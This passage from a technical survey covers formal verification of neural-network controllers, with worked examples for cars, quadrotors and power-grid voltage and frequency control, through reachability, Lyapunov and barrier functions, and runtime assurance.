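Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the random inputs so that each state produces exactly one image. They also trained the model to match the controller's actions as well as the pixels. On four simulated tasks, the older kind of model produced reachable sets between 2 and 637 times larger. Part of this gain comes from omitting real uncertainty, since a model with one image per state cannot represent changes in lighting.

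Even in their system, the image model and controller together caused 67% to 78% of the excess size of the reachable sets, depending on the task, and the plant's physics caused the rest. Better bounds on the networks are therefore valuable, but they take time to compute. For a braking car, Geng and colleagues compared four ways of computing the range of the requirement's robustness, where a narrower range is better.

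| Bounds on the networks | Width of the range | Time per starting box |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 1.96 | 0.13 s |
| Linear bounds, fast version | 0.62 | 1.9 s |
| Linear bounds, full version | 0.23 | 98 s |
| Star sets (zonotopes with extra constraints on the multipliers) | 0.21 | 149 s |

Checking more boxes cannot make up for the looseness of plain intervals. On two of the other tasks, plain intervals checked about nine times as many boxes as the fast linear bounds in the same time but proved nothing, while the linear bounds settled more than 70% of the starting states on each task.

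*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) kept the variation but tied it to physical conditions, such as lighting. It also developed a stronger verification procedure and tested it on a car that must brake for an obstacle, using 32-by-32-pixel images and 20 commands per second. The starting distances and speeds form a grid of 10,000 cells. With an older greyscale image model, an earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. The new procedure settled all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding a collision in each of the other 3,464. Backward analysis alone accounted for 3,774 of the proofs. The whole run took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

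Most of the collisions are unavoidable. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 57 metres to stop under full braking at 7.93 m/s², and no controller could avoid a crash from roughly 32% of the grid.

Akinwande and colleagues used their own colour image model and settled over 80% of the cells in 550 hours. Nearly all the remaining cells were still unanalysed. They had replaced the benchmark's original network for estimating distance with a simpler one, which raised the average error from 0.17 to 0.38 metres. But in ten hours of computing, they could prove 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with the original. A developer who needs a proof may therefore have to accept less accurate perception.

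All these proofs show that the car stops if the camera produces only images that the image model can generate, but nobody has proved that the camera meets this condition. Both teams measured how closely their models match a sample of simulator images. Glare, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar vehicle ahead could produce an image that the model cannot generate.

The model's images don't have to match the real ones pixel for pixel, because the camera affects the car only through the controller's actions. If engineers knew that the braking commands for real and modeled images never differ by more than δ, they could widen the computed range of actions by δ at every step, and the proof would apply to the real camera. But this bound would have to hold for every image the car might encounter, and a sample of images can support only a statistical bound. Geng and colleagues suggest, as future work, statistically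 bounding the difference between the closed loop with the real camera and the one with the model.

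## Proving stability and safety for all time

Reachability analysis covers a limited time, but many requirements have no time limit. A quadrotor should hover until someone lands it, and an inverter should keep its voltage steady for years. Engineers can prove that a controller meets such requirements by finding a function of the state that changes in the right direction at every step. They only need to check one step from each state, because every later step starts from a state that the check already covers.

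### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target state x*, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If the closed loop moves from x to x⁺ in one sampling period, the conditions on a region S around the target are

V(x*) = 0
V(x) > 0 for every other x in S
V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. As long as the state stays in S, V after t steps is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state settles at the target.

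An example is the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, whose state grows by 20% per step when u = 0. The controller sets u = −x, clipped to [−1, 1] because the actuator has limited strength. Two ReLU neurons can represent this controller: u = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−1 − x) − 1.

Let V = x². When |x| ≤ 1, the next state is 0.2x. When 1 < x < 5, the next state is 1.2x − 1, which is positive and smaller than x. The same holds with signs reversed for negative x, so V falls at every step from any nonzero start with |x| < 5, and the state converges to zero. At x = 5, the strongest command exactly cancels the growth and the state stays at 5. The region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system settles at its target, is therefore |x| < 5.

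No single κ works for this whole region, because the decrease in V approaches zero as |x| approaches 5. For |x| below 4, the next state is less than 0.95 times as large, so V falls to less than 0.9025 of its value and κ = 0.09 works. This guarantees that |x| shrinks by a factor of 100 within 98 steps, although it takes only ten from x = 3.9.

A suitable V is harder to find when the state consists of several numbers. The quadrotor height controller u = 2e − v, where e is the distance still to climb and v the climbing speed, took the aircraft from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.496, 0.216) in one step. The obvious candidate e² + v² rises from 0.290 to 0.293, because the aircraft gains speed faster than it closes the distance. The function 5e² − 2ev + 2v² falls from 1.130 to 1.109, and it also falls from every other state except the target, so the controller is stable. A counterexample to a Lyapunov condition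 may therefore show only that V is the wrong function, whereas a simulated run that breaks the specification shows that the closed loop fails.

### Keeping trajectories inside the region

S must be invariant, meaning that no trajectory that starts in S ever leaves it. The conditions do not cover states outside S, so a trajectory that leaves S loses its guarantee. Suppose a different closed loop has x⁺ = −0.9x between −1 and 4, and engineers check only that range. V = x² falls by 19% at each nonzero state in the range, but x = 4 moves to −3.6, which is outside it.

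The usual choice for S is a level set, all the states where V is below some number ρ. A trajectory cannot leave it while V keeps falling. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) defines S as the part of a box B where V < ρ, and requires the next state to stay in B. Earlier methods accepted only level sets that fit inside the box. For example, a plant might have two state variables that both shrink by 10% per step. If B limits each variable to between −1 and 1 and V is the sum of their squares, the earlier methods prove convergence only from inside the circle of radius 1, which fills 79% of the box. The new conditions prove convergence from the whole box.

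### Checking a curved region with boxes

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN check a condition over a box, but a level set usually has a curved edge that moves whenever training changes V. Yang and colleagues solve this by rewriting the condition as an implication that must hold for every x in B:

if V(x) < ρ, then V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B

A state outside the level set satisfies the implication automatically. A verifier can treat the whole statement as one number that must never be positive:

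g(x) = min(ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + distance of x⁺ outside B)

In the one-variable example, let B run from −6 to 6, with ρ = 16 and κ = 0.09. At x = 5.5 the state grows, but the implication still holds because V is 30.25, which exceeds ρ. At x = 3, V falls from 9 to 6.76, which is below the permitted 8.19. If ρ were 25, x = 4.9 would be a counterexample, because V falls only from 24.01 to 23.81. Bisection would find that the largest valid ρ is about 16.5.

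The verifier then uses branch and bound. Boxes far outside the level set are easy to dismiss, but those around the target are hard because V and its required decrease both approach zero there, so the bounds must be tight. Yang and colleagues therefore modified α,β-CROWN to prefer splits at the target.

For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, a gradient-based search could always find counterexamples during training when the researchers required V to fall throughout the box. Using the implication instead, they trained a controller and proved it stable.

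### Barrier functions

Safety does not require the state to settle anywhere. A barrier function h marks a safe set, the states where h(x) ≥ 0, which must exclude every unsafe state. For a given controller in continuous time, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x) whenever h(x) ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so no trajectory gets out.

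A cart is d metres from a wall, and its controller sets its speed directly. With h = d and α = 1 per second, the cart may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is two metres away and up to 0.1 m/s when it is ten centimetres away, so it never reaches the wall.

A control barrier function requires only that some available command meets the condition. For a plant that obeys dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, write this as

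∇h(x)·f(x) + max over u of ∇h(x)·g(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0

where ∇h lists how fast h changes with each state variable. The function has to respect the limits of the machine. If a car can only brake at a rate b instead of choosing its speed, h = d fails, since no command can save a car that touches the wall at full speed. The function h = d − v²/(2b) works. It is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, and full braking keeps it constant. At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the safe set starts 40 metres from the wall.

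Proving that a control barrier function is valid shows that a safe command always exists, but not that the learned controller chooses it. Engineers can verify that the controller's own commands satisfy the barrier condition, or use the function at run time to override unsafe commands.

Vertovec and colleagues trained neural networks as control barrier functions for plants with two to four state variables. The condition for a valid barrier function multiplies the network's gradient by the plant's dynamics, so they extended bound propagation to gradients and enclosed each product between linear functions. They proved all six of their networks valid, in between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes each. The exact solver dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two networks that the new method proved in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, and dReal timed out on two others. Difficulty varied widely even between networks of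 the same size. The fastest proof examined 1,432 regions and the slowest examined three million.

Their formula covers a limited range of states and includes no condition at the edge of that range. The safe set therefore must stay away from the edge, or engineers must show separately that trajectories cannot leave through it. The Lyapunov implication avoids this problem by requiring the next state to be in B.

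### Training a controller together with its proof

A controller trained only for performance may have no Lyapunov function that anyone can find. Researchers therefore often train two networks at once, one for the controller and one for V. They can build some of the conditions into the networks' formulas. Yang and colleagues, for example, use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + a weighted distance from x to x*

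where φ is a neural network. Whatever its weights, V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The controller's formula similarly ensures that its command at the target is the one that holds the plant still.

This second precaution is easy to overlook. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) examined controllers that other researchers had released with claims of stability. One of them output a command of 0.3733 at a target where the correct command was zero. The plant would not have stayed at its target, so no proof of convergence could have been valid.

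Training has to supply the remaining condition, the decrease in V. Counterexample-guided training repeats two steps:

1. Search the box for states that violate the condition, using a gradient attack like α,β-CROWN's.
2. Add these states to the training data and adjust both networks to reduce the violations.

When the search stops finding violations, a verifier checks the whole box. Earlier researchers used slow exact solvers to find the counterexamples. Yang and colleagues showed that the faster gradient search was good enough, so the verifier only had to run after training. Training must also reward a large region of attraction, because a V that exceeds ρ almost everywhere satisfies the implication without stabilizing the system.

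Their hardest task was a quadrotor that flies at a constant height and senses its surroundings only through six lidar beams, which measure distance with light. A third network estimates the aircraft's state from these readings, so the proof covers eight numbers, four for the state and four for the errors in the estimates. The proof took 8.9 hours. The researchers also found that an earlier team's verification program had missed parts of the box for a vertical-take-off aircraft. After they corrected the program, the earlier training method no longer worked on that aircraft.

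Counterexample-guided training removes violations at individual states but does nothing to tighten the verifier's bounds. Certified training reduces the bounds themselves, as with the dispatch networks whose training included worst-case violations. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) divide B into small boxes and minimise

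average over boxes of [max(0, bound + ε) + λ max(0, worst found + ε)] + size term

"Bound" is a guaranteed upper limit on g in the box, and "worst found" is the highest value of g that a gradient search finds there. The small number ε sets a safety margin, λ sets the weight of the search, and the size term rewards a large region of attraction. After each pass through the data, the program splits every box it has not yet proved. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. By the end of training, the bounds had proved 95.6% of them, and α,β-CROWN started from these boxes to finish the rest.

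The table compares the two methods. The last column gives the volume of the region of attraction that Shi and colleagues proved, divided by the volume of their box B.

| Task | State variables | Proof time, Yang and colleagues | Proof time, Shi and colleagues | Growth of the proved region | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times | 88% |
| Path tracking, wide steering limit | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 1.1 times | 58% |
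| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 2.0 times | 52% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | – | 8% |
| Vertical-take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 16 s | – | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16.5 times | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times | 0.1% |

Comparing regions by volume exaggerates their differences when there are many state variables. With eight variables, a region 42% as wide as the box in each direction fills only 0.1% of it, and a 164-fold increase in volume makes a region only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The proof times exclude training, which took two hours for the lidar quadrotor. Without the boxes from training, α,β-CROWN had not finished the quadrotor proof after 12 hours.

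### Where dimension stops the method

In the proofs by Shi and colleagues, the number of boxes α,β-CROWN checked rose from about 18,000 for the cart-pole, with four state variables, to 154 million for the planar quadrotor, with six, and 2.7 billion for the lidar quadrotor, with eight. A full quadrotor has 12 state variables. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on neurons instead of state variables, but they have not tried it for this problem.

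Their proofs apply to a formula that advances the plant one time step at a time. A proof about continuous motion must instead show that ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, where f is now the state's rate of change under the controller. This is harder because the condition multiplies ∇V by f, and linear bounds on products are loose.

Li and colleagues work in continuous time and train V to approximate the distance from the target summed along the whole trajectory. In the one-variable example, the distances from x = 3.9 add up to about 22, while from x = 5 every step adds 5, so the total grows without limit. When this total is rescaled to between 0 and 1, it reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. The training program can then sample states on both sides of the estimated edge and enlarge its search box as the region grows. A second stage of counterexample-guided training removes the remaining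 violations.

The evidence they could obtain got weaker as the number of state variables rose.

| System | State variables | Strongest evidence | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and other small systems | 2 | Proof of convergence | 3 to 4 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Proof of convergence | 21 h |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Proof that trajectories never leave one level set | 58 h |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | A million simulated trajectories that all converged | – |

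The proofs of convergence show that trajectories enter a region around the target, less than 0.1% of the region of attraction, and stay there. dReal took between two minutes and 11 hours on the two-variable systems and gave no answer for the cart-pole.

For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues report a region of attraction with about 150,000 times the volume of the best earlier one, or about seven times the width in each direction. A gradient search found no counterexamples in this region, but no proof covers it, so the evidence is much weaker than for the earlier, smaller regions, which were proved. The proof in the table shows only that the aircraft stays within certain limits, not that it ever reaches a steady hover.

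The full quadrotor failed the gradient search, which kept finding states where V did not decrease. If the million simulated starts were a random sample, they support a 95% upper bound of about three failures per million starts. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues skipped the counterexample stage for the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. All the simulated trajectories converged, but none of the controllers passed the gradient search.

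Reachability analysis makes the opposite trade. CORA's quadrotor proof covered all 12 state variables but only five seconds of flight.

### Proving a safe envelope first

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by analyzing the physics and the network separately. They first write an envelope, a rule that lists the permitted commands in each state, and prove that any controller following it keeps the plant safe forever. They then verify that the network follows the rule, which requires checking only one decision at a time.

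KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with decisions by software. People guide it through a proof, and it checks every step. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists proofs for highway lane controllers, elevators and surgical robots in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a simplified car. The car is at position p and must keep p above zero. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The envelope permits v only if

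p + Tv > 0

For example, with T = 0.5 seconds and p = 3 metres, the car may reverse at any speed below 6 m/s. Its position then stays positive until the next decision, when the same reasoning applies, so by induction it stays positive for a trip of any length. If a network π chooses the velocity, it remains to prove that p + Tπ(p) > 0 for every positive p, which an ordinary network verifier can do.

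Realistic envelopes contain squares and products, which most network verifiers do not accept. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) enclose these terms between linear functions and pass the result to a standard verifier. Wherever the verifier reports a violation, they find the surrounding region in which no ReLU switches between on and off. The network is linear there, so an exact solver can quickly check whether the violation is real.

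They applied the method to neural networks that generate collision-avoidance advice for pilots, using an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. Each network has 270 ReLU neurons, and the previous advice determines which network is used. When the other aircraft flies level, two of the eight cases are safe for unlimited time, except for "clear of conflict" advice, which the analysis excluded. Each of the two proofs took about 20 minutes. The other six cases are unsafe. In one example, the advice switches from climbing to descending, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, they found counterexamples even in the two cases that were safe in level flight.

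The 2025 study by Prebet and colleagues concerns a car that follows another on a single-lane highway. Let b be the braking rate that the following car can guarantee, b₁ the hardest braking of the car in front, L the length of a car and T the longest time between decisions. If the following car would still be moving after T seconds, it may choose an acceleration a of at least −b only if

x + v²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2) + L < x₁ + v₁²/(2b₁)

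where x and v are its own position and speed, and x₁ and v₁ are those of the car in front. The left side allows for T seconds at acceleration a followed by braking to a stop. The right side is where the front car stops if it brakes as hard as it can.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², b₁ = 8 m/s², L = 5 metres and T = 1 second. The following car must brake if it is less than 69 metres behind. It may hold its speed beyond that distance and accelerate at 5 m/s² beyond 104 metres. If it starts less than 39 metres behind, even immediate braking may not prevent a collision, so the proof excludes such starts.

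Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a car following the envelope never hits the car in front, however long the trip. The proof holds for any values of the constants and allows the reaction time and braking force to vary within their limits.

When the researchers turned to the neural network, they found that the simulator did not match its written specification. The specification defined "brake" as slowing down, but in the simulator the command only lowered a target speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The envelope's guarantee did not apply to controllers trained that way, so they trained a new network whose commands set the acceleration directly.

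The new network was still unsafe, and so was an improved version. Checking them took 3.6 and 1.9 hours respectively. For the first network, the study lists 538 examples of unsafe behaviour in the simulator's default traffic, including one in which braking could have avoided a crash. Even a successful check would have guaranteed safety only if each car in the traffic further ahead was slower than the one in front of it.

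## Voltage and frequency controllers built to be stable

Engineers can choose a form of network that is stable whatever its weights, rather than train a network and then try to prove it stable. Training then affects only how well the controller performs. One proof on paper covers every network of that form, so engineers don't have to run a verifier after each retraining. Researchers have done this for frequency and voltage control, where simplified models of the grid have known Lyapunov functions.

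This kind of proof also scales better to large systems than branch-and-bound. A grid with ten generators has 20 state variables, an angle and a speed for each generator, while the branch-and-bound proof for the lidar quadrotor covered eight.

### Frequency and the swing equation

Suppose one generator feeds a grid so large that the grid's own frequency never changes. Let ω be the generator's deviation from that frequency and δ the angle by which its rotor leads the grid. The swing equation is Newton's law for the rotor:

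dδ/dt = ω
M dω/dt = p − Dω − u(ω) − B sin δ

Here M is the inertia, p the power driving the generator, D its natural damping and B sin δ the power flowing into the grid. The controller sets u(ω), the power that a nearby inverter absorbs. When the frequency is low, u should be negative, so that the inverter supplies power instead.

The generator can rest at the angle δ* where B sin δ* = p. Its energy relative to that state is

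V = ½Mω² + B(cos δ* − cos δ) − p(δ − δ*)

The first term is energy of motion, and the other two are energy stored in the angle. V changes at the rate Mω(dω/dt) + (B sin δ − p)ω. Substituting the swing equation cancels p and B sin δ, which leaves

dV/dt = −Dω² − ωu(ω)

Any response with u(0) = 0 and the same sign as ω therefore never adds energy. With D = 1 and ω = −0.2, a response of u = −0.6 gives dV/dt = −0.04 − 0.12 = −0.16. With u = 0.4, which has the wrong sign, dV/dt is +0.04 and the swings grow. V stops falling momentarily when ω is zero, but the generator cannot rest at a wrong angle because the unbalanced power sets it moving again.

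With several generators, the right sign is not enough. After a loss of generation they may settle at a common deviation ω* that is not zero, and the inverters' contribution to dV/dt becomes

−Σ (ωᵢ − ω*)(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*))

Suppose ω* = 0.1 and an inverter absorbs 0.5 at that deviation but only 0.3 at ω = 0.2. Both responses have the right sign, yet at ω = 0.2 the inverter contributes −(0.1)(−0.2) = +0.02. To rule this out, the response has to be monotone, so that it never decreases as ω rises. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) proved that monotone responses through zero stabilize the whole network. The condition does not involve M, D, B or the layout of the lines, so it still holds if engineers have those wrong or the grid changes.

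The guarantee covers only some starting states. In the one-generator case with p = 0 and M = B = 1, the stored energy peaks at 2, when δ is 180°. A generator that passes δ = 0 at ω = 3 has an energy of 4.5, and with a total damping of 0.1 it loses less than 1 on the way to 180°. It therefore passes that angle and falls out of step with the grid. Two identical generators obey an equation of the same form, so they can also fall out of step with each other after starting less than 90° apart. Cui and colleagues' theorem is therefore too broad in including every state in which connected generators are less than 90° apart, whatever their speeds. The starting energy also has to be low enough to keep them within that range.

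### Forcing a network to be monotone

Cui and colleagues built each controller from one layer of ReLU neurons that switch on in sequence. For positive ω, a three-neuron version might be

u(ω) = 4 ReLU(ω) − 3 ReLU(ω − 0.05) + 2 ReLU(ω − 0.1)

The function's slope is 4 at first, 4 − 3 = 1 after 0.05 and 1 + 2 = 3 after 0.1. One weight is negative, but the function always rises because the running total of the weights never drops below zero. During training, the program adjusts the slopes (4, 1 and 3) and calculates the weights as the differences between them. It keeps the slopes from going negative, so no training step can produce a decreasing response.

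A mirror-image group of neurons handles negative ω, and two more ReLUs clip the output to the inverter's limits. With enough neurons, this form can approximate any smooth monotone response through zero. The four-neuron Volt-Var curve has the same structure but slopes downwards.

### Voltage and the limit on slope

A distribution feeder is the tree of lines that carries power from a substation to customers. In a common linear approximation, its voltages are

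v = Xq + constant

where q lists the reactive power from each inverter, and the matrix X gives the effect of each inverter on each bus. The constant depends on demand and solar output, which the proof treats as fixed while the voltages settle.

Each inverter measures only its own voltage error eᵢ = vᵢ − target and lowers its reactive power by fᵢ(eᵢ) at every update. The errors then follow e⁺ = e − Xf(e). For V = eᵀX⁻¹e, multiplying out gives

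V⁺ − V = −2eᵀf + fᵀXf ≤ −Σ fᵢ(2eᵢ − λfᵢ)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of X, the most by which X can stretch a vector. If each fᵢ(0) = 0 and each slope lies above 0 and below 2/λ, then fᵢ lies between 0 and 2eᵢ/λ. Every nonzero error then makes its term in the sum positive, so V falls until all the errors are zero.

Take a feeder with two buses in a row, whose line sections have reactances of 0.2 and 0.3. Reactive power at either bus flows through the first section, so

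X = [0.2 0.2; 0.2 0.5]

The matrix has eigenvalues 0.6 and 0.1, so the slope limit is 2/0.6 = 3.33. Suppose both inverters use f(e) = 2e and the voltages start 4% and 6% low. The inverters raise their reactive power by 0.08 and 0.12, which lifts the voltages by 0.04 and 0.076. Bus 1 is then on target, bus 2 is 1.6% high, and V falls from 0.0093 to 0.0009.

With a slope of 3.5, errors of −3% and −6% become +3.3% and +6.6%, and they keep growing by 10% per update. Testing one inverter at a time would not reveal this instability, because either inverter would settle if the other held its output constant. Bus 2's error, for example, would then shrink by 25% per update.

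A single limit for every bus is stricter than necessary. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, give each bus its own limit kᵢ, provided that 2X⁻¹ minus the diagonal matrix of the limits is positive definite. In the two-bus example, if the slope at bus 2 stays below 2.5, the slope at bus 1 can be anything up to 6. They choose the limits by maximizing a sum of log kᵢ, weighted to favour the buses that matter most.

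The upper limit on the controller's slope also depends on how often the inverters update. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, treated the adjustment as continuous and needed only a strictly monotone response. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control*, extended the proof to discrete updates. If the controller sets how fast reactive power changes, its slope limit is inversely proportional to the time between updates, so a thousand updates per second allow a slope 1,000 times steeper than one update per second. Feng, Shi and colleagues argue that real inverters are fast enough to meet the limit in most cases, which would leave monotonicity as the only requirement and remove the need to know X.

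### What the restriction gains and costs

Feng and colleagues compared three controllers trained by reinforcement learning: a linear response, a monotone network and an unconstrained network. They ran 500 scenarios on each of four simulated feeders, with voltages starting 5% to 15% from nominal. A run failed if a controlled bus was still more than 5% from nominal at the end. The middle columns show the average number of updates until the voltages recovered.

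| Feeder | Linear | Monotone network | Unconstrained network, successful runs only | Unconstrained runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 buses, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 123 buses, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 29.1 | 63% |
| 13 buses, unbalanced three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 5.4 | 66% |
| 123 buses, unbalanced three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 6.1 | 57% |

The monotone network never failed, and it used 18% to 36% less reactive power than the linear controller. The simulator used the full nonlinear equations, which the proof does not cover, so the tests add evidence beyond the proof. With no failures in 500 scenarios on each feeder, the 95% upper confidence bound on each feeder's failure rate in similar scenarios is about 0.6%.

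The first row shows most clearly how much the restriction reduces performance. The unconstrained network succeeded in 96% of those scenarios and took about half as long to recover. On the other three feeders, it succeeded in only 34% to 43% of runs. Those successful runs may have been the easier ones, so its advantage there is uncertain.

On a 33-bus feeder, Cui, Li and Zhang measured average costs of 0.44 for the best linear controller, 0.38 for a neural network with one slope limit for all buses, and 0.36 for a neural network with a separate limit for each bus. An unconstrained neural network made the voltages oscillate widely.

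Cui, Jiang and Zhang simulated frequency control on the New England test grid, which has 39 buses and ten generators. Their monotone controllers had about 11% lower cost than linear ones with optimized slopes. An unconstrained network was unstable in use, even though its cost settled at a finite value during training. Each training run covered only two seconds, which may have been too short for growing swings to add much to the cost. Neither of these studies reports how often unconstrained training produces an unstable controller.

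### Softer constraints

The frequency proof assumes lossless lines and constant voltage magnitudes. No formula for a Lyapunov function is available when lines have losses, so *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) trains a second network to serve as one and penalizes the controller when it violates the Lyapunov conditions. The resulting controller cut costs by about 19% relative to a linear response, compared with 14% for one trained without the penalty. A training penalty does not guarantee that the conditions hold, so the controller still needs a separate proof.

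Some recent work on voltage also uses a softer constraint. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) limits the expected total of voltage violations and raises the penalty during training when violations exceed the limit. Because this limit applies to an average over scenarios, a controller could meet it and still oscillate in one scenario out of 100.

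### Delays, limits and changing feeders

The voltage proof assumes that each inverter acts on its present voltage. If measurements arrive one update late, a linear controller with the same slope at every bus is stable only below 1/λ, half the previous limit. In the two-bus example, the limit drops from 3.33 to 1.67. The controller with a slope of 2, which almost corrected both voltages in one update, would now oscillate, with errors growing by about 10% per update. If the delay stays fixed at τ seconds, more frequent updates do not solve this, because the slope of the rate of change still has to stay below about π/(2λτ).

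Inverters also have a limited supply of reactive power. Feng and colleagues' theorem requires a response that grows without bound as the voltage error grows, which no real inverter can provide. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, include the limits in the proof. Their network φ maps voltages to a permitted amount of reactive power, and each inverter moves a fraction ε of the way towards it at every update:

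q⁺ = q + ε(φ(v) − q)

Because both q and φ(v) are within the limits, q⁺ is too. The voltages converge if φ never increases with voltage and ε is below both 1 and 2/(1 + L²‖X‖²), where L is the steepest slope of φ and ‖X‖ equals λ. For the two-bus feeder with L = 2, ε must be below 0.82.

These controllers converge to a steady state, but not necessarily to the target. Suppose the voltage at a single bus with X = 0.5 would be 6% low without control, and φ outputs twice the voltage error. The voltage settles 3% low, where the inverter supplies 0.06 and raises the voltage by 0.03. A stability proof therefore does not show that the voltage meets its legal limits. The generators may likewise settle at a nonzero ω*. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) addresses this frequency error by applying a monotone network to an accumulated error signal, so that the frequency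 returns to nominal.

Yuan and colleagues also let inverters use their neighbours' voltages. The controllers then have to be monotone only as a group:

Σ (φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v′))(vᵢ − v′ᵢ) ≤ 0 for any two sets of voltages v and v′

One inverter may violate monotonicity if the others compensate. To guarantee the condition, Yuan and colleagues use input convex neural networks, which can represent only bowl-shaped functions. The negative gradient of such a function always satisfies the condition. In simulations of the microgrid at the University of California, San Diego, with real campus data, the learned controllers performed better with communication. The proof covers any pattern of communication links but uses the linear voltage model. They note that for the true equations it guarantees convergence only from near the steady state, and they have not calculated how near.

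Utilities often reconfigure feeders by opening and closing switches, which changes X. Monotonicity remains the right condition, but the upper slope limit changes. If the reactances in the two-bus example doubled, λ would rise to 1.2 and the limit would fall to 1.67, so a slope of 2 would no longer be safe. Engineers can leave a margin for the worst configuration, but this makes control slower in the others.

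Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, instead let each inverter retune the slope of a linear controller from its own voltage record. Their objective adds up eᵀX⁻¹e over time and penalizes steep slopes. For a single update, the gradient with respect to inverter i's slope is

−2 eᵢ(0) eᵢ(1) + a penalty proportional to the slope

In the two-bus example, bus 2 went from −0.06 to +0.016. It overshot, so its first term is +0.0019, which pushes the inverter's slope down. Bus 1 landed on target, so its first term is zero. The inverters can calculate this without X or any communication. However, they also need a permitted range for each slope, and engineers must know something about X if they want the upper end of that range to guarantee stability.

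For unbalanced feeders, whose three phases carry different loads, Feng and colleagues use a separate monotone network for each phase. Their proof further requires that each phase's voltage depend more on its own reactive power than on that of the other two phases combined. They expect most real lines to meet this condition. The guarantee covers only buses that have a controller, and only three buses had one in their single-phase 13-bus test.

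### Grids with few spinning generators

Inverters have no rotor, but engineers can program one to imitate a rotating generator, whose motion the swing equation describes. The filters and internal control loops of this "virtual synchronous generator" add behaviour that the equation omits. *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) trains neural networks from recorded states and actions so that the closed loop dissipates energy. One test simulated a single virtual synchronous generator that acted every half a millisecond. After a short circuit, it stayed synchronised with the grid only with the added control. The simulation included the filters and internal loops, but the controller used only frequency and angle, so the test is evidence that the controller tolerates some dynamics that it does not observe.

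*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) removes the requirement that the controller be a monotone function of one measurement. It separates the network's weights from its activation functions and, as in bound propagation, bounds each activation between two straight lines. These bounds yield a Lyapunov condition on the weights, and the ADMM algorithm trains the network to imitate an expert while meeting that condition. However, the proof depends on a model of the particular microgrid, whereas Cui, Jiang and Zhang's condition needs no values for inertia, damping or line strength.

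## Supervising a learned controller while it runs

Many learned controllers are too large to prove safe, and developers keep retraining them. Engineers can still use such a controller if a simpler program, the supervisor, checks its commands as it runs and overrides the dangerous ones. They call this runtime assurance. Engineers then prove the safety of the supervisor and the plant, so the proof remains valid when the learned controller changes.

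*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This supervisor works without information about what is flying the aircraft, so the same design can supervise a neural network.

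### The Simplex architecture

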